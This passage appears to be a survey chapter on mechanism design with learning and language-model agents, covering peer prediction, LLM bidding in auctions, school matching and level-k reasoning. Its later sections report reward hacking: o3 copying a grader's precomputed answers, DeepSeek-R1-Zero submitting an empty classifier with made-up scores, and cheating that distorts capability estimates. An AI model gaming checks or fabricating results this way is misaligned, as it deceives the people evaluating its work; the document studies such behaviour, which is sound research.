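Always reporting "noisy" is still an equilibrium. If Bob does so, Alice gets 0 whatever she reports, so she has no reason to switch to honesty. The losing bidder is in the same position, since all of its bids earn nothing. But the honest equilibrium now gives higher rewards than the uninformative one. If Alice and Bob both report the opposite of what they observe, they earn as much as they would by being honest. Reports alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases, but a designer who also knows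 whether noisy restaurants are more common than quiet ones can correct for this.

### When learners settle on honest reports

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) examines whether learners reach the honest equilibrium. In every round, each of two agents chooses whether to report its signal honestly, report the opposite, or report 1 or 0 regardless of the signal.

Feng and colleagues prove that low regret doesn't guarantee honesty in peer prediction either. For any scheme that bases payment on a fixed number of recent reports, some regret-minimising algorithms never converge to honest reporting. The agents in the proof agree on a sequence of reports in advance and ignore what they observe, much like the bidders who rotate through matching bids.

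Their positive result covers algorithms that choose based on the total payoff each option would have earned over all past rounds. The rule for choosing must stay the same over time, treat the options alike, and favour those with higher totals. As one option's lead grows, the probability of choosing it must approach 1. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets these requirements. If both agents use such algorithms and a further condition, described below, holds, they almost surely end up either both reporting honestly or both reporting the opposite.

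The penalty term keeps either agent from settling permanently on uninformative reports. If Alice always reports 1, each round pays her 1 if Bob reported 1 this time, minus 1 if he reported 1 last time. Over many rounds, all but the first and last of these terms cancel, so her total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honest and opposite reports always sum to zero, so at least one is zero or more. Feng and colleagues show that an agent then chooses that option with probability at least 1/4.

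By chance, both agents eventually come to favour honest reports, or both come to favour opposite reports, and the shared preference then reinforces itself. In the restaurant example, if Bob is honest, Alice's total for honest reports grows by 0.195 per round on average, while her total for opposite reports falls by the same amount. After 100 rounds, her total for honest reports is about 39 higher than her total for opposite reports and about 20 higher than her totals for the uninformative options. If one agent favours honest reports and the other favours opposite reports, both lose money on average, and the lead of each agent's favoured option shrinks until one of them switches.

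The additional condition corrects an error in the version published in 2022. It requires the probability of choosing a trailing option to fall quickly as the leading option's lead grows. If this probability were 1 divided by the lead, the agents would never stop choosing trailing options altogether. The lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the expected number of such choices would grow like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which has no limit. Under multiplicative weights the probability falls exponentially, so the agents eventually stop choosing trailing options. Without the condition, Feng and colleagues can still show that the probability of choosing the leading option approaches 1, which would be good enough for most purposes.

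The theorem applies to two agents and two possible observations. Feng and colleagues don't claim that their simulations confirm it. The simulated observations violated one of its assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted agents that settled on the same uninformative report.

A greater limitation is that the agents have only four options. Shnayder and colleagues mention work by Gao and others on people who coordinate on something other than what they are supposed to report. Suppose half of the restaurants have names with an even number of letters, and Alice and Bob write "noisy" only for those. Their reports always match on the same restaurant and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 per round, compared with 0.195 for honest reporting. Agents restricted to the four options can't discover this strategy, but learners that can base their reports on anything they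 see might. Gao and others suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth, which is possible only where someone can establish it.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models have far more than four ways to answer a question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train them when no reliable judge is available. Several models (the "participants") answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

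log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimated probability of the first from 2 to 10 percent, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If it lowers the probability to 1 percent, the score is about −0.7. The scheme repeats this for every pair of participants. The expert only has to predict one participant's answer from another's, without judging which is right.

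For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the scoring. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter judge.

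The pairs came from answers that models had already written, so the training never rewarded the model for finding new ways to raise its score. The training therefore provides little evidence about whether continued training against the score would lead models to collude.

In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction separated the groups better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also appeared with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

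Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can largely predict an answer alone and gains little from hearing a witness. An honest witness helps a weak juror much more, and a dishonest one does more damage, because a weak juror depends on the witness.

The difference in size between expert and participant does not alone determine how well the method works. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy above the deceptive one on 80 percent of questions when the participant had 3 billion parameters, and on 54 percent when the participant was its own size. But a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44 percent of questions when the participants had 7 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on 74 percent with participants of its own size.

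Peer prediction also isn't a general replacement for a good judge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct when the expert had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. When the researchers averaged scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and negative for general knowledge.

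The theoretical guarantee resembles the one for Alice and Bob. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When beliefs differ, this is still approximately true if the pool of models is large and varied. But the guarantee covers only a participant that deviates alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

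## Language models as bidders and applicants

A multiplicative-weights bidder starts with random bids, but a language model already has bidding tendencies from its training text, which includes advice to bidders and worked answers to exam questions. Its performance depends on whether those tendencies suit the auction's rules.

Feedback may do little to change these habits. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* reports a test in which GPT-4o played 15 rounds of sealed auctions and saw all the bids and its own profit after each round. Its average error in second-price auctions was 12.8 percent in the first five rounds and 14.5 percent in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In first-price auctions, it was 25.2 percent in both periods. The model's parameters don't change during such a test, so it can learn only from the history in its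 prompt.

### Sealed bids and clocks

The study's main auctions gave no feedback. Three copies of the same model bid against each other once. Each received the rules, a value and an instruction to maximise its expected profit, then wrote a short plan and made its bid. The researchers measured errors as

deviation = 100 × (average distance between bid and benchmark) / (average benchmark)

The benchmark in second-price and clock auctions is the bidder's value. In first-price auctions it is the equilibrium bid, which is two thirds of the value when there are three bidders. The table covers auctions in which the bidders' values tend to rise and fall together. The average value was about $24.50, so a deviation of 10.7 percent is roughly $2.60. The number of usable bids is in brackets.

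| Bidders | Sealed second-price | Clock, exits visible | Clock, exits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% (291) | 0.8% (106) | 0.5% (114) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% (90) | 5.7% (46) | 0.0% (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% (87) | 0.0% (2) | 1.3% (46) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.4% (87) | none | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% (90) | 104.1% (8) | 67.0% (2) |

Only four of the ten clock results for models are based on more than eight bids, and both results of 0.0 percent are based on only two bids. A clock auction also doesn't show when the winner would have quit, so the clock figures cover only losing bidders. The clock's advantage is therefore well supported for GPT-4o but less so for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which each have usable data for only one kind of clock.

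The human figures are also rough. The researchers worked from the published summary statistics of the original experiments, fitting a simple model to them and simulating individual bids from it. The statistics are compatible with figures from 6.8 to 11.7 percent for the sealed auction and from 2.0 to 5.4 percent for the clock auction with visible exits.

In the sealed auction, GPT-4o's bids deviated from the bidder's value about as much as people's did, but usually in the opposite direction. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2 percent, 80 percent of people's were too high, while 92 percent of GPT-4o's were too low. GPT-4o did equally well whether or not it could see rivals drop out, although seeing this helps people considerably.

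GPT-5 mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, bid close to its value in the sealed auction but never completed a clock auction, because its responses described the dominant strategy instead of giving "stay" or "exit" at each price. The clock format makes it easier to see that honest bidding is the best strategy. This doesn't help a model that already identifies that strategy, and the extra steps add more points at which it can fail.

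### One habit for every payment rule

*Engineering Simplicity*, which shares three authors with the first study, examines the plans that models wrote before bidding. When a plan included a dollar amount, the bid nearly always matched it. The most common plan in sealed second-price auctions was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin.

Bidding below one's value makes sense in a first-price auction, where it is an obvious manipulation, but GPT-4o also did it in second-price and third-price auctions. It bid 82 percent of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88 percent in the other two. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and equilibrium bids are above value. GPT-4o stated a plan to bid below value in 66 percent of cases in first-price auctions, 68 percent in second-price auctions and 60 percent in third-price auctions.

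GPT-4o's bid shading in first-price auctions is weak evidence that it worked out the manipulation from the rules, because it would probably have bid much the same if the rules had made shading a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku adjusted its bids more, from 98 percent of its value in first-price auctions to 107 percent in the other two formats.

These models also did not make full use of the manipulation. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the equilibrium bid in the first study's first-price auctions, they bid too high between 86 and 98 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly two thirds of its value.

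### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

*Engineering Simplicity* also tests whether extra text in the prompt improves bids in a sealed second-price auction. The table gives the average distance between the bid and the bidder's value, pooled over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

| Added text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bidder wins or loses, and notes that her bid doesn't set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
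| States only that the bid determines whether she wins, not what she pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know this about each other | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two improvements appeared in all four models, but they narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the testing of twenty changes. About 40 percent of the sealed-bid plans were exact copies of another plan the same model wrote for the same value, so there are fewer independent observations than bids.

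The worst-case prompt covers part of the comparison that defines an obvious manipulation, but it made no clear difference overall. One likely reason is that every bid up to the bidder's value has the same worst-case payoff, zero. Considering worst cases can therefore help a model avoid overbidding, but these models mostly underbid.

Asking about rivals probably hurt because the right bid doesn't depend on them. The models talked more about their rivals and bid further from their values. The statement about rationality may have helped because it was followed by a question about whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would adopt, which hints that there is one.

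The plans didn't reliably show which prompts improved the bids. With the second prompt in the table, bids improved substantially, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point that the bid doesn't set the price. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans mentioning worst cases from 2 to 43 percent without clearly improving the bids. A written plan can accurately predict a model's bid without showing much about why the model chose it.

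In the first study, describing the sealed auction as a rising clock cut GPT-4o's deviation from 11.8 to 6.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's deviation fell only from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, and the share of its bids within 2 percent of its value dropped from 28 to 7 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's deviation rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. The researchers suggest that Gemini had little error to remove, which could explain why it didn't improve but not why its deviation nearly doubled.

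### The right answer to a different auction

More capable models make almost no errors in the standard second-price auction. In a separate test in *Engineering Simplicity*, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted bids that differed from their values by an average of $0.03. Many of their plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

These arguments could come from reasoning about the rules or from recognising a famous auction. Rewording the payment rule helps to distinguish the two. The new wording describes a "price to win", set by the highest bid from any other player, and a bidder who exceeds this price wins and pays it. The auction is the same, but its description no longer includes the phrase "second-highest bid".

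GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their exact values. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. Across the whole test, Sonnet 5 derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction in 145 of its plans, mostly under this wording. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. For an average value of $24.50, this is about $8 too low, which accounts for nearly all of Sonnet 5's error.

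This is good evidence that Sonnet 5 partly relied on recall. It apparently matched the description to the wrong textbook problem and then solved that problem correctly. GPT-5 may have succeeded because it recognises the second-price auction in more forms than Sonnet 5 does, rather than because it reasoned from the rules.

A stricter test would use problems where the standard advice to bid one's value fails. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The highest bidder usually has one of the most optimistic estimates, so she tends to overpay unless her bid allows for the likelihood that, if she wins, her estimate was too high. This "winner's curse" is a failure of contingent reasoning.

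GPT-5 mini bid nearly perfectly with private values but deviated by 30 percent in first-price common-value auctions and 15 percent in second-price ones (30 observations each). In the first-price version, GPT-4o lost an average of $2.54 when it won against three other bidders and $5.55 when it won against six, and it never made a profit in the larger auctions. Textbooks cover the winner's curse, so training on text about a problem is evidently not enough for a model to bid well.

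Language models could also recall strategies that take several steps. Models bidding in simulated eBay-style auctions could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. The eventual winner made its last increase in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 auctions that late bids could extend. A simple reinforcement learner would need repeated auctions to discover the value of waiting, but these models had no such practice. Last-minute bidding on eBay is widely documented, so they may have learned the tactic from text.

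### Exact truthfulness and small samples

Language models can differ greatly in how often they bid their exact values, even when the bidder who values the item most always wins. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed-bid auctions of a single item with each of two models. They used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which in this case is the same as a second-price auction. One model bid its exact value in every auction, while the other did so in only one of its 30. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, because the second model's bids were close to its values.

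Thirty trials are enough to establish a difference this large, but a model that reports truthfully in all 30 could still have a misreporting rate of up to about 10%.

The negotiation results are less clear. When agents bargained in free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97 percent of trials and the other in 93.3 percent. A structured sequence of offers raised both to 100 percent, but that is only one more agreement in 30 negotiations for the first model and two more for the second. An earlier analysis had shown a much larger gap between the two models, mostly because the software had failed to detect some agreements. Albayaydh and Zhao also found that outcomes varied less when a program checked each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it.

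### Ranking schools

Under student-proposing deferred acceptance, a model that represents a student has no reason to misreport her preferences. In *Engineering Simplicity*, four copies of a model ranked four schools with one seat each. Each prompt gave the student's true preference order, her priority at every school and which schools were generally popular. On average, the four older models put 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. Four schools form six pairs, so this could mean that about one list in four had two neighbouring schools swapped.

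Adding an explanation that a rejection only sends a student on to her next choice cut these errors to 0.2 percent. Prompts to look ahead raised the error rate. It rose to 7.8 percent when the prompt asked which school the student would apply to after a rejection and whether this should affect her ranking, and to 5.1 percent when the prompt asked the models to consider two rejections. GPT-4o and Gemma accounted for most of the increase.

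An honest ranking requires no lookahead, so encouraging lookahead may have led the models to find opportunities for manipulation that didn't exist. But the one-step prompt was also a leading question, because asking whether a rejection should change the ranking suggests that it should. This suggestion may have had more effect than the lookahead.

The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version that asks students in turn whether a particular school is their favourite of those remaining. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes in 188 and 179 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. In most of its mistakes, Claude turned down the school that should have been its favourite. These error rates are per decision rather than per pair of schools, so they don't show whether asking about one school at a time worked better than asking for a full ranking.

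### Honesty where some lies pay

Evidence on the obvious/non-obvious distinction has to come from mechanisms in which agents can sometimes gain by lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares five mechanisms in markets that match each applicant with one partner. Three are strategy-proof for applicants: deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order. Applicants can sometimes gain by lying in the other two, the Boston mechanism and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA).

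Hoshino and colleagues count a report as truthful only if the whole submitted ranking matches the applicant's true one. Under deferred acceptance and EADA, language models were truthful substantially more often than people in comparable experiments. In one human experiment with deferred acceptance, 45 to 55 percent of subjects were truthful. Top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful reports than EADA, even though, of the two, only EADA rewards some lies.

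EADA starts with deferred acceptance and looks for applications that hurt another student without helping the applicant. For example, a school may hold Kate's application, reject Ida because of it, and later reject Kate too. EADA cancels Kate's application to that school and runs the process again. If students consent to these cancellations, nobody ends up worse off than under deferred acceptance. EADA is therefore stable-dominating, and by Troyan and Morrill's result it is not obviously manipulable. The Boston mechanism is obviously manipulable, as the earlier example of the student with top priority at Birch shows.

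A similar example shows what a lie under EADA involves. Ida prefers Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar. She has top priority at Birch and higher priority than Jack at Cedar. At Ash, Jack has the highest priority, followed by Kate and then Ida. Kate lists Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third. Ida considers lying by listing Cedar above Birch.

| Jack's list | Ida's honest list (Ash, Birch, Cedar) | Ida's false list (Ash, Cedar, Birch) |
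|---|---|---|
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | Birch | Ash |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Cedar |

In the first case, the false list makes Ida apply to Cedar after Ash rejects her. She displaces Jack, who then displaces Kate at Ash. Kate's application to Ash has kept Ida out without getting Kate a place there, so EADA cancels it and Ida gets Ash. In the second case, Jack doesn't compete for Cedar, so EADA has no application to cancel and Ida stays at Cedar, her true last choice. Her best result is Ash with either list, but an honest list never leaves her worse off than Birch.

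Models that mostly report honestly under EADA behave as the theory of obvious manipulations would predict, but there are simpler explanations. If the prompt states an applicant's true ranking, as in *Engineering Simplicity*, a model can be honest by copying it. A model that always copies would also be honest under the Boston mechanism, so honesty under EADA supports the theory only if the same model, with the same kind of prompt, lies more under Boston. Even that difference could come from recall of the large economics literature on how families game the Boston mechanism.

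If the prompt given to Ida's model includes Jack's and Kate's lists and everyone's priorities, the model can calculate whether the false list will get her into Ash. The theory of obvious manipulations describes agents who don't know what the others will report, so it makes no prediction in this case.

Truth-telling rates also don't show whether the lies helped the student. A lie that swaps two schools that would never have admitted her counts the same as one that loses her a place at Birch. A researcher can tell them apart by rerunning the mechanism with the student's true list, keeping everyone else's report fixed, and comparing her two placements.

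## Why a fixed level of rationality is a poor assumption

In second-price auctions, GPT-4o tended to bid below its value, while several newer models bid almost exactly their value. A designer who had fitted an auction to GPT-4o's habits would have fitted it to a model that many users have since replaced. Theories of mechanism design for limited agents run a similar risk when they rely on these premises:

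- The designer knows what the agents can work out.
- That ability stays the same while the mechanism runs.
- Agents who can't work out that a manipulation pays won't use it.

Troyan and Morrill proved only that an agent who knows nothing but the menus can't recognise a non-obvious manipulation. A designer who expects honest reports because a mechanism is not obviously manipulable (NOM) must also assume that her agents know only the menus, won't learn more, and won't arrive at a manipulation in some other way.

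### How well a designer can know her agents

Level-k is one of the main theories of limited reasoning in mechanism design. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule, the "anchor", without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 agent makes the best response to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent to level-1 agents, and so on. For example, suppose many players each pick a whole number up to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players pick 22 and level-3 players pick 15. The level counts steps of reasoning about other agents, not how many of its own moves an agent plans.

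An agent's level is hard to infer from its behaviour. In the guessing game, everyone from level 9 upwards picks 1. In other games, even low levels can lead to the same action. Suppose two drivers want to avoid each other, and each can take a bridge or a tunnel. If level-0 drivers take the bridge, level-1 drivers take the tunnel and level-2 drivers take the bridge again. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) identifies this problem in a simple version of a negotiation game that researchers had used to measure strategic depth. Level-0 and level-2 agents make the same proposal, regardless of the anchor or what the items are worth to them. A better test uses games in which each level up to some maximum leads to a different action, but it still can't measure levels above that maximum.

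Some designers may not need to know agents' levels of reasoning. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, study a designer who wants the right outcome for every combination of levels from 1 upwards. Börgers and Li (2018) note in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* that an agent in such a mechanism gains nothing by thinking beyond level 2. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports a similar limit from the Russian literature, where in one class of two-person games a player never gains by reasoning about the other beyond rank two. An agent whose reasoning deepened from level 2 to level 10 would therefore not disrupt a level-k mechanism of this kind, which is a good defence of level-k design.

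However, the designer gains little by assuming that reasoning is limited. De Clippel and colleagues show that if a rule works for level-k agents whatever the anchor, it must satisfy incentive constraints that are only slightly weaker than the standard ones. In later work, *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2023), they found one advantage. When the designer's model may contain small mistakes, the requirements for fully rational agents become very demanding, while those for level-k agents hardly change. But this result doesn't cover a shift from level-k reasoning to trial and error, which is too large a change to count as a small mistake in the model.

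Larger gains from assuming limited reasoning depend on exactly how agents are assumed to reason. Kneeland shows in *Mechanism design with level-k types* that a designer can always get a level-k buyer and seller to trade efficiently, which is generally impossible with fully rational traders unless someone subsidises the trade. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) attributes a positive result by the economist Vincent Crawford to the absence of level-2 agents from his model. A result like that might fail if some agents began to think one step further, or if they stopped reasoning from an anchor and learned from what the other side does.

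### A proposed lookahead for language models

Levels of rationality describe how an agent reasons about others. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), proposes a fixed limit on how far ahead language models look. An agent is (k*, ε)-rational if it correctly evaluates everything that can happen within k* steps and has at most probability ε of failing to choose the best strategy it can find within that range. The definition allows mistakes beyond k* steps.

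Guo sets k* at 2 and estimates ε from 500 game instances, including a small allowance for prompts that change a model's preferences. The estimates are 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 15.7% for GPT-4, 20.7% for Llama-3-70B and 22.0% for Mixtral-8x22B. All four models are now old, and Guo expects the values to change with new versions.

These figures measure how often each model goes wrong in games that need at most two steps. They don't show that any of the models has a lookahead of two, because a model might do equally well in games that need three. The error rates are also high for a mechanism with many decisions. If GPT-4 had an independent 15.7 percent chance of error in each decision, it would make ten decisions without an error only 18 percent of the time.

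Guo also argues that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which generalise the second-price auction, fail for language models because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. But the proof reverses the sign of the standard payment. In a single-item auction, this would pay the winner the second-highest bid instead of charging it, so even a bidder with no use for the item would want to win. With the correct sign, the agent never gains from the misreport in the proof. A user may still have trouble making her agent report her values under every prompt, but that is a different problem from an agent that profits by lying. Guo's framework is also unreplicated, and this error affects one of its main arguments.

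### How behaviour changes with training

Retraining an agent makes even an accurate measurement of it out of date. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each model could run commands and read and write files in a closed environment. The models could solve the tasks honestly or take shortcuts. The software separately scored whether the result was correct and whether the model had exploited the set-up.

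In one task, a model had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to find a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copy them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained classifier, and submitted an empty file along with made-up scores.

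The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1–2.6% | 10.0–18.5% |
| Task success | 77.8% | 81.2% |
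| Exploit rate on harder versions of the tasks | 3.9% | 22.3% |

A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one pair of models. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in whether it used reinforcement learning. The number of exploits is also small. Each model faced 240 separate steps and 35 chains of linked tasks, so 0.6 percent is about two exploits and 13.9 percent is about 38. The paper reports V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent in each of the four task families, but a single exploit in one family would be more than 1 percent, so those rates can't be simple proportions of the sample described.

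The benchmark measures how often a model takes a shortcut when it has an honest alternative, so the comparison also doesn't show that R1-Zero reasons better. The two models' success rates are close, and V3 may have been able to find the same shortcuts but not used them. Training may therefore have changed R1-Zero's inclination to exploit the tasks more than its ability. Either way, a designer who tested V3 would have had a poor guide to R1-Zero's behavior.

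Newer models don't always exploit more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts in 3.9 percent of cases, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on the standard tasks and succeeded slightly more often. A theory with a single scale of rationality can't account for models becoming more capable and less manipulative at the same time.

A model's exploit rate also depends on the task. Thaman made tasks harder by adding data and tightening limits, while keeping the same shortcuts available. The median honest solution rose from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent, which could be chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be. So a designer who makes the honest work harder can see more manipulation from the same agent.

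### Thresholds and time horizons

An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly as its capability increases. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes neural networks of different sizes trained on rewards that were slightly wrong. In one simulation, a network controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, but the real aim was a short average journey time. Smaller networks merged into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop before merging, so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car made no progress. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

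There is good evidence that language models' abilities are rising quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. (METR afterwards made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent.)

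The time horizon doesn't measure planning depth. A long task can consist of many easy steps that the model can choose without looking ahead, while a chess problem that takes a person only a minute may require planning several moves. The time horizon can also rise because a model makes fewer mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability 99 percent and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5 percent it has an even chance of finishing 138, so its horizon doubles even if it plans no further ahead.

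Cheating complicates the measurement further. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 percent of eight-hour tasks and gets a passing score on another 20 percent by cheating. Its horizon is longer than eight hours if cheating counts as success and shorter if it counts as failure. Manipulation can therefore distort the time horizons that a designer might use to predict how much manipulation to expect.

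### Manipulations that nobody worked out

Some models of manipulation exclude learned strategies by assumption. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling to work. The regulator infers each person's type from their past choices and pays more to those who need more persuading, so a keen cyclist might pretend to be a reluctant one.

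Earlier work let people simply declare a false type. Araldo and colleagues make them live up to it, which costs the cyclist rides that she would have enjoyed. In simulations based on travel data from London, honest people did better than impostors. The paper's general guarantee covers only the early rounds. Imitation can't pay in round t if

t < 1 + (2/d)(c/R)²

where c is the smallest cost of imitation per round, R is what the impostor gains when the payment goes from its lowest to its highest level, and d measures how well a single choice distinguishes the two types. If c is a quarter of R and d is 0.05, the guarantee ends after three rounds. If d is 0.005, it lasts for 25, because the regulator takes longer to be taken in.

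Araldo and colleagues assume that a manipulator imitates one of the existing types and sticks to it. They justify this by bounded rationality, which they say rules out the kind of long-term planning that reinforcement learning produces. The assumption is reasonable for the people they model, but less so if a traveller leaves the decision to an app.

In an invented example, there are two types of people, cyclists who ride on 90 percent of days and drivers who ride on 10 percent. The regulator pays £0.90 per ride to anyone whose record looks more like a driver's, which here means anyone who has ridden on fewer than half of the days so far, and pays nothing to the rest. Each ride that a cyclist gives up costs her £0.50, and the payment doesn't affect how often honest people ride.

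| What the cyclist does | Payments per day | Cost of missed rides per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides on 90% of days (honest) | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Rides on 10% of days (imitates a driver) | £0.09 | £0.40 | −£0.31 |
| Rides on just under 50% of days | about £0.45 | about £0.20 | about £0.25 |

Staying just below the regulator's dividing line is profitable, but imitating a driver is not. An app could discover this without any theory of how the regulator classifies people, by trying a different riding frequency each month and comparing the monthly totals. If it credited each choice only with that day's result, it would probably miss this strategy, because a missed ride costs money that day and affects payments only later.

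Such an app would be like the Q-learning bidders that learned to collude with no model of the auction. If the average gain is tiny, learning may take tens of thousands of rounds, but the agent can still get there. Language models may also skip the reasoning. In Thaman's tests, 28 percent of exploits by models that show their reasoning came without any stated rationale. This is only weak evidence, because the models may have reasoned without writing it down.

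### The case for assuming rationality

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, defend the usual simplifying assumption that agents maximise their own payoff. They argue that economists adopt it deliberately, because it reduces complicated behaviour to a manageable description of incentives that carries over between settings. They add that the assumption may suit language-model agents better than people, since developers explicitly train those agents to optimise an objective.

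This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its inference from training to deployment is uncertain. A model trained to score well on mathematics and programming doesn't necessarily try to maximise a bidder's profit. When the wording changed, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a correct derivation for the wrong auction. Still, newer models' nearly exact bids in standard second-price auctions suggest the assumption is becoming more accurate, at least for well-known mechanisms.

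If agents become more rational, the consequences depend on the mechanism. Strategy-proof rules benefit, because a more rational agent is more likely to recognise that honesty is its best choice, although learning algorithms can still miss the truthful strategy when their rivals' behaviour no longer gives them useful feedback. Rules that are merely not obviously manipulable (NOM) lose whatever protection they had because agents failed to notice profitable lies.

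In the earlier uniform-price auction, which is NOM, a bidder values two units at 10 and 6 and pays the highest losing bid for each one she wins. Suppose she knows that her only rival wants a single unit and is equally likely to bid any amount r from 0 to 10. If she bids truthfully, there are two cases:

- If r is below 6, she wins both units at a price of r each and makes 16 − 2r, which averages 10.
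- If r is above 6, she wins one unit at a price of 6 and makes 4.

Her average payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If she hides her interest in the second unit, she always wins one unit for free and her payoff is 10. Any agent that maximizes expected payoff would lie if it had this information.

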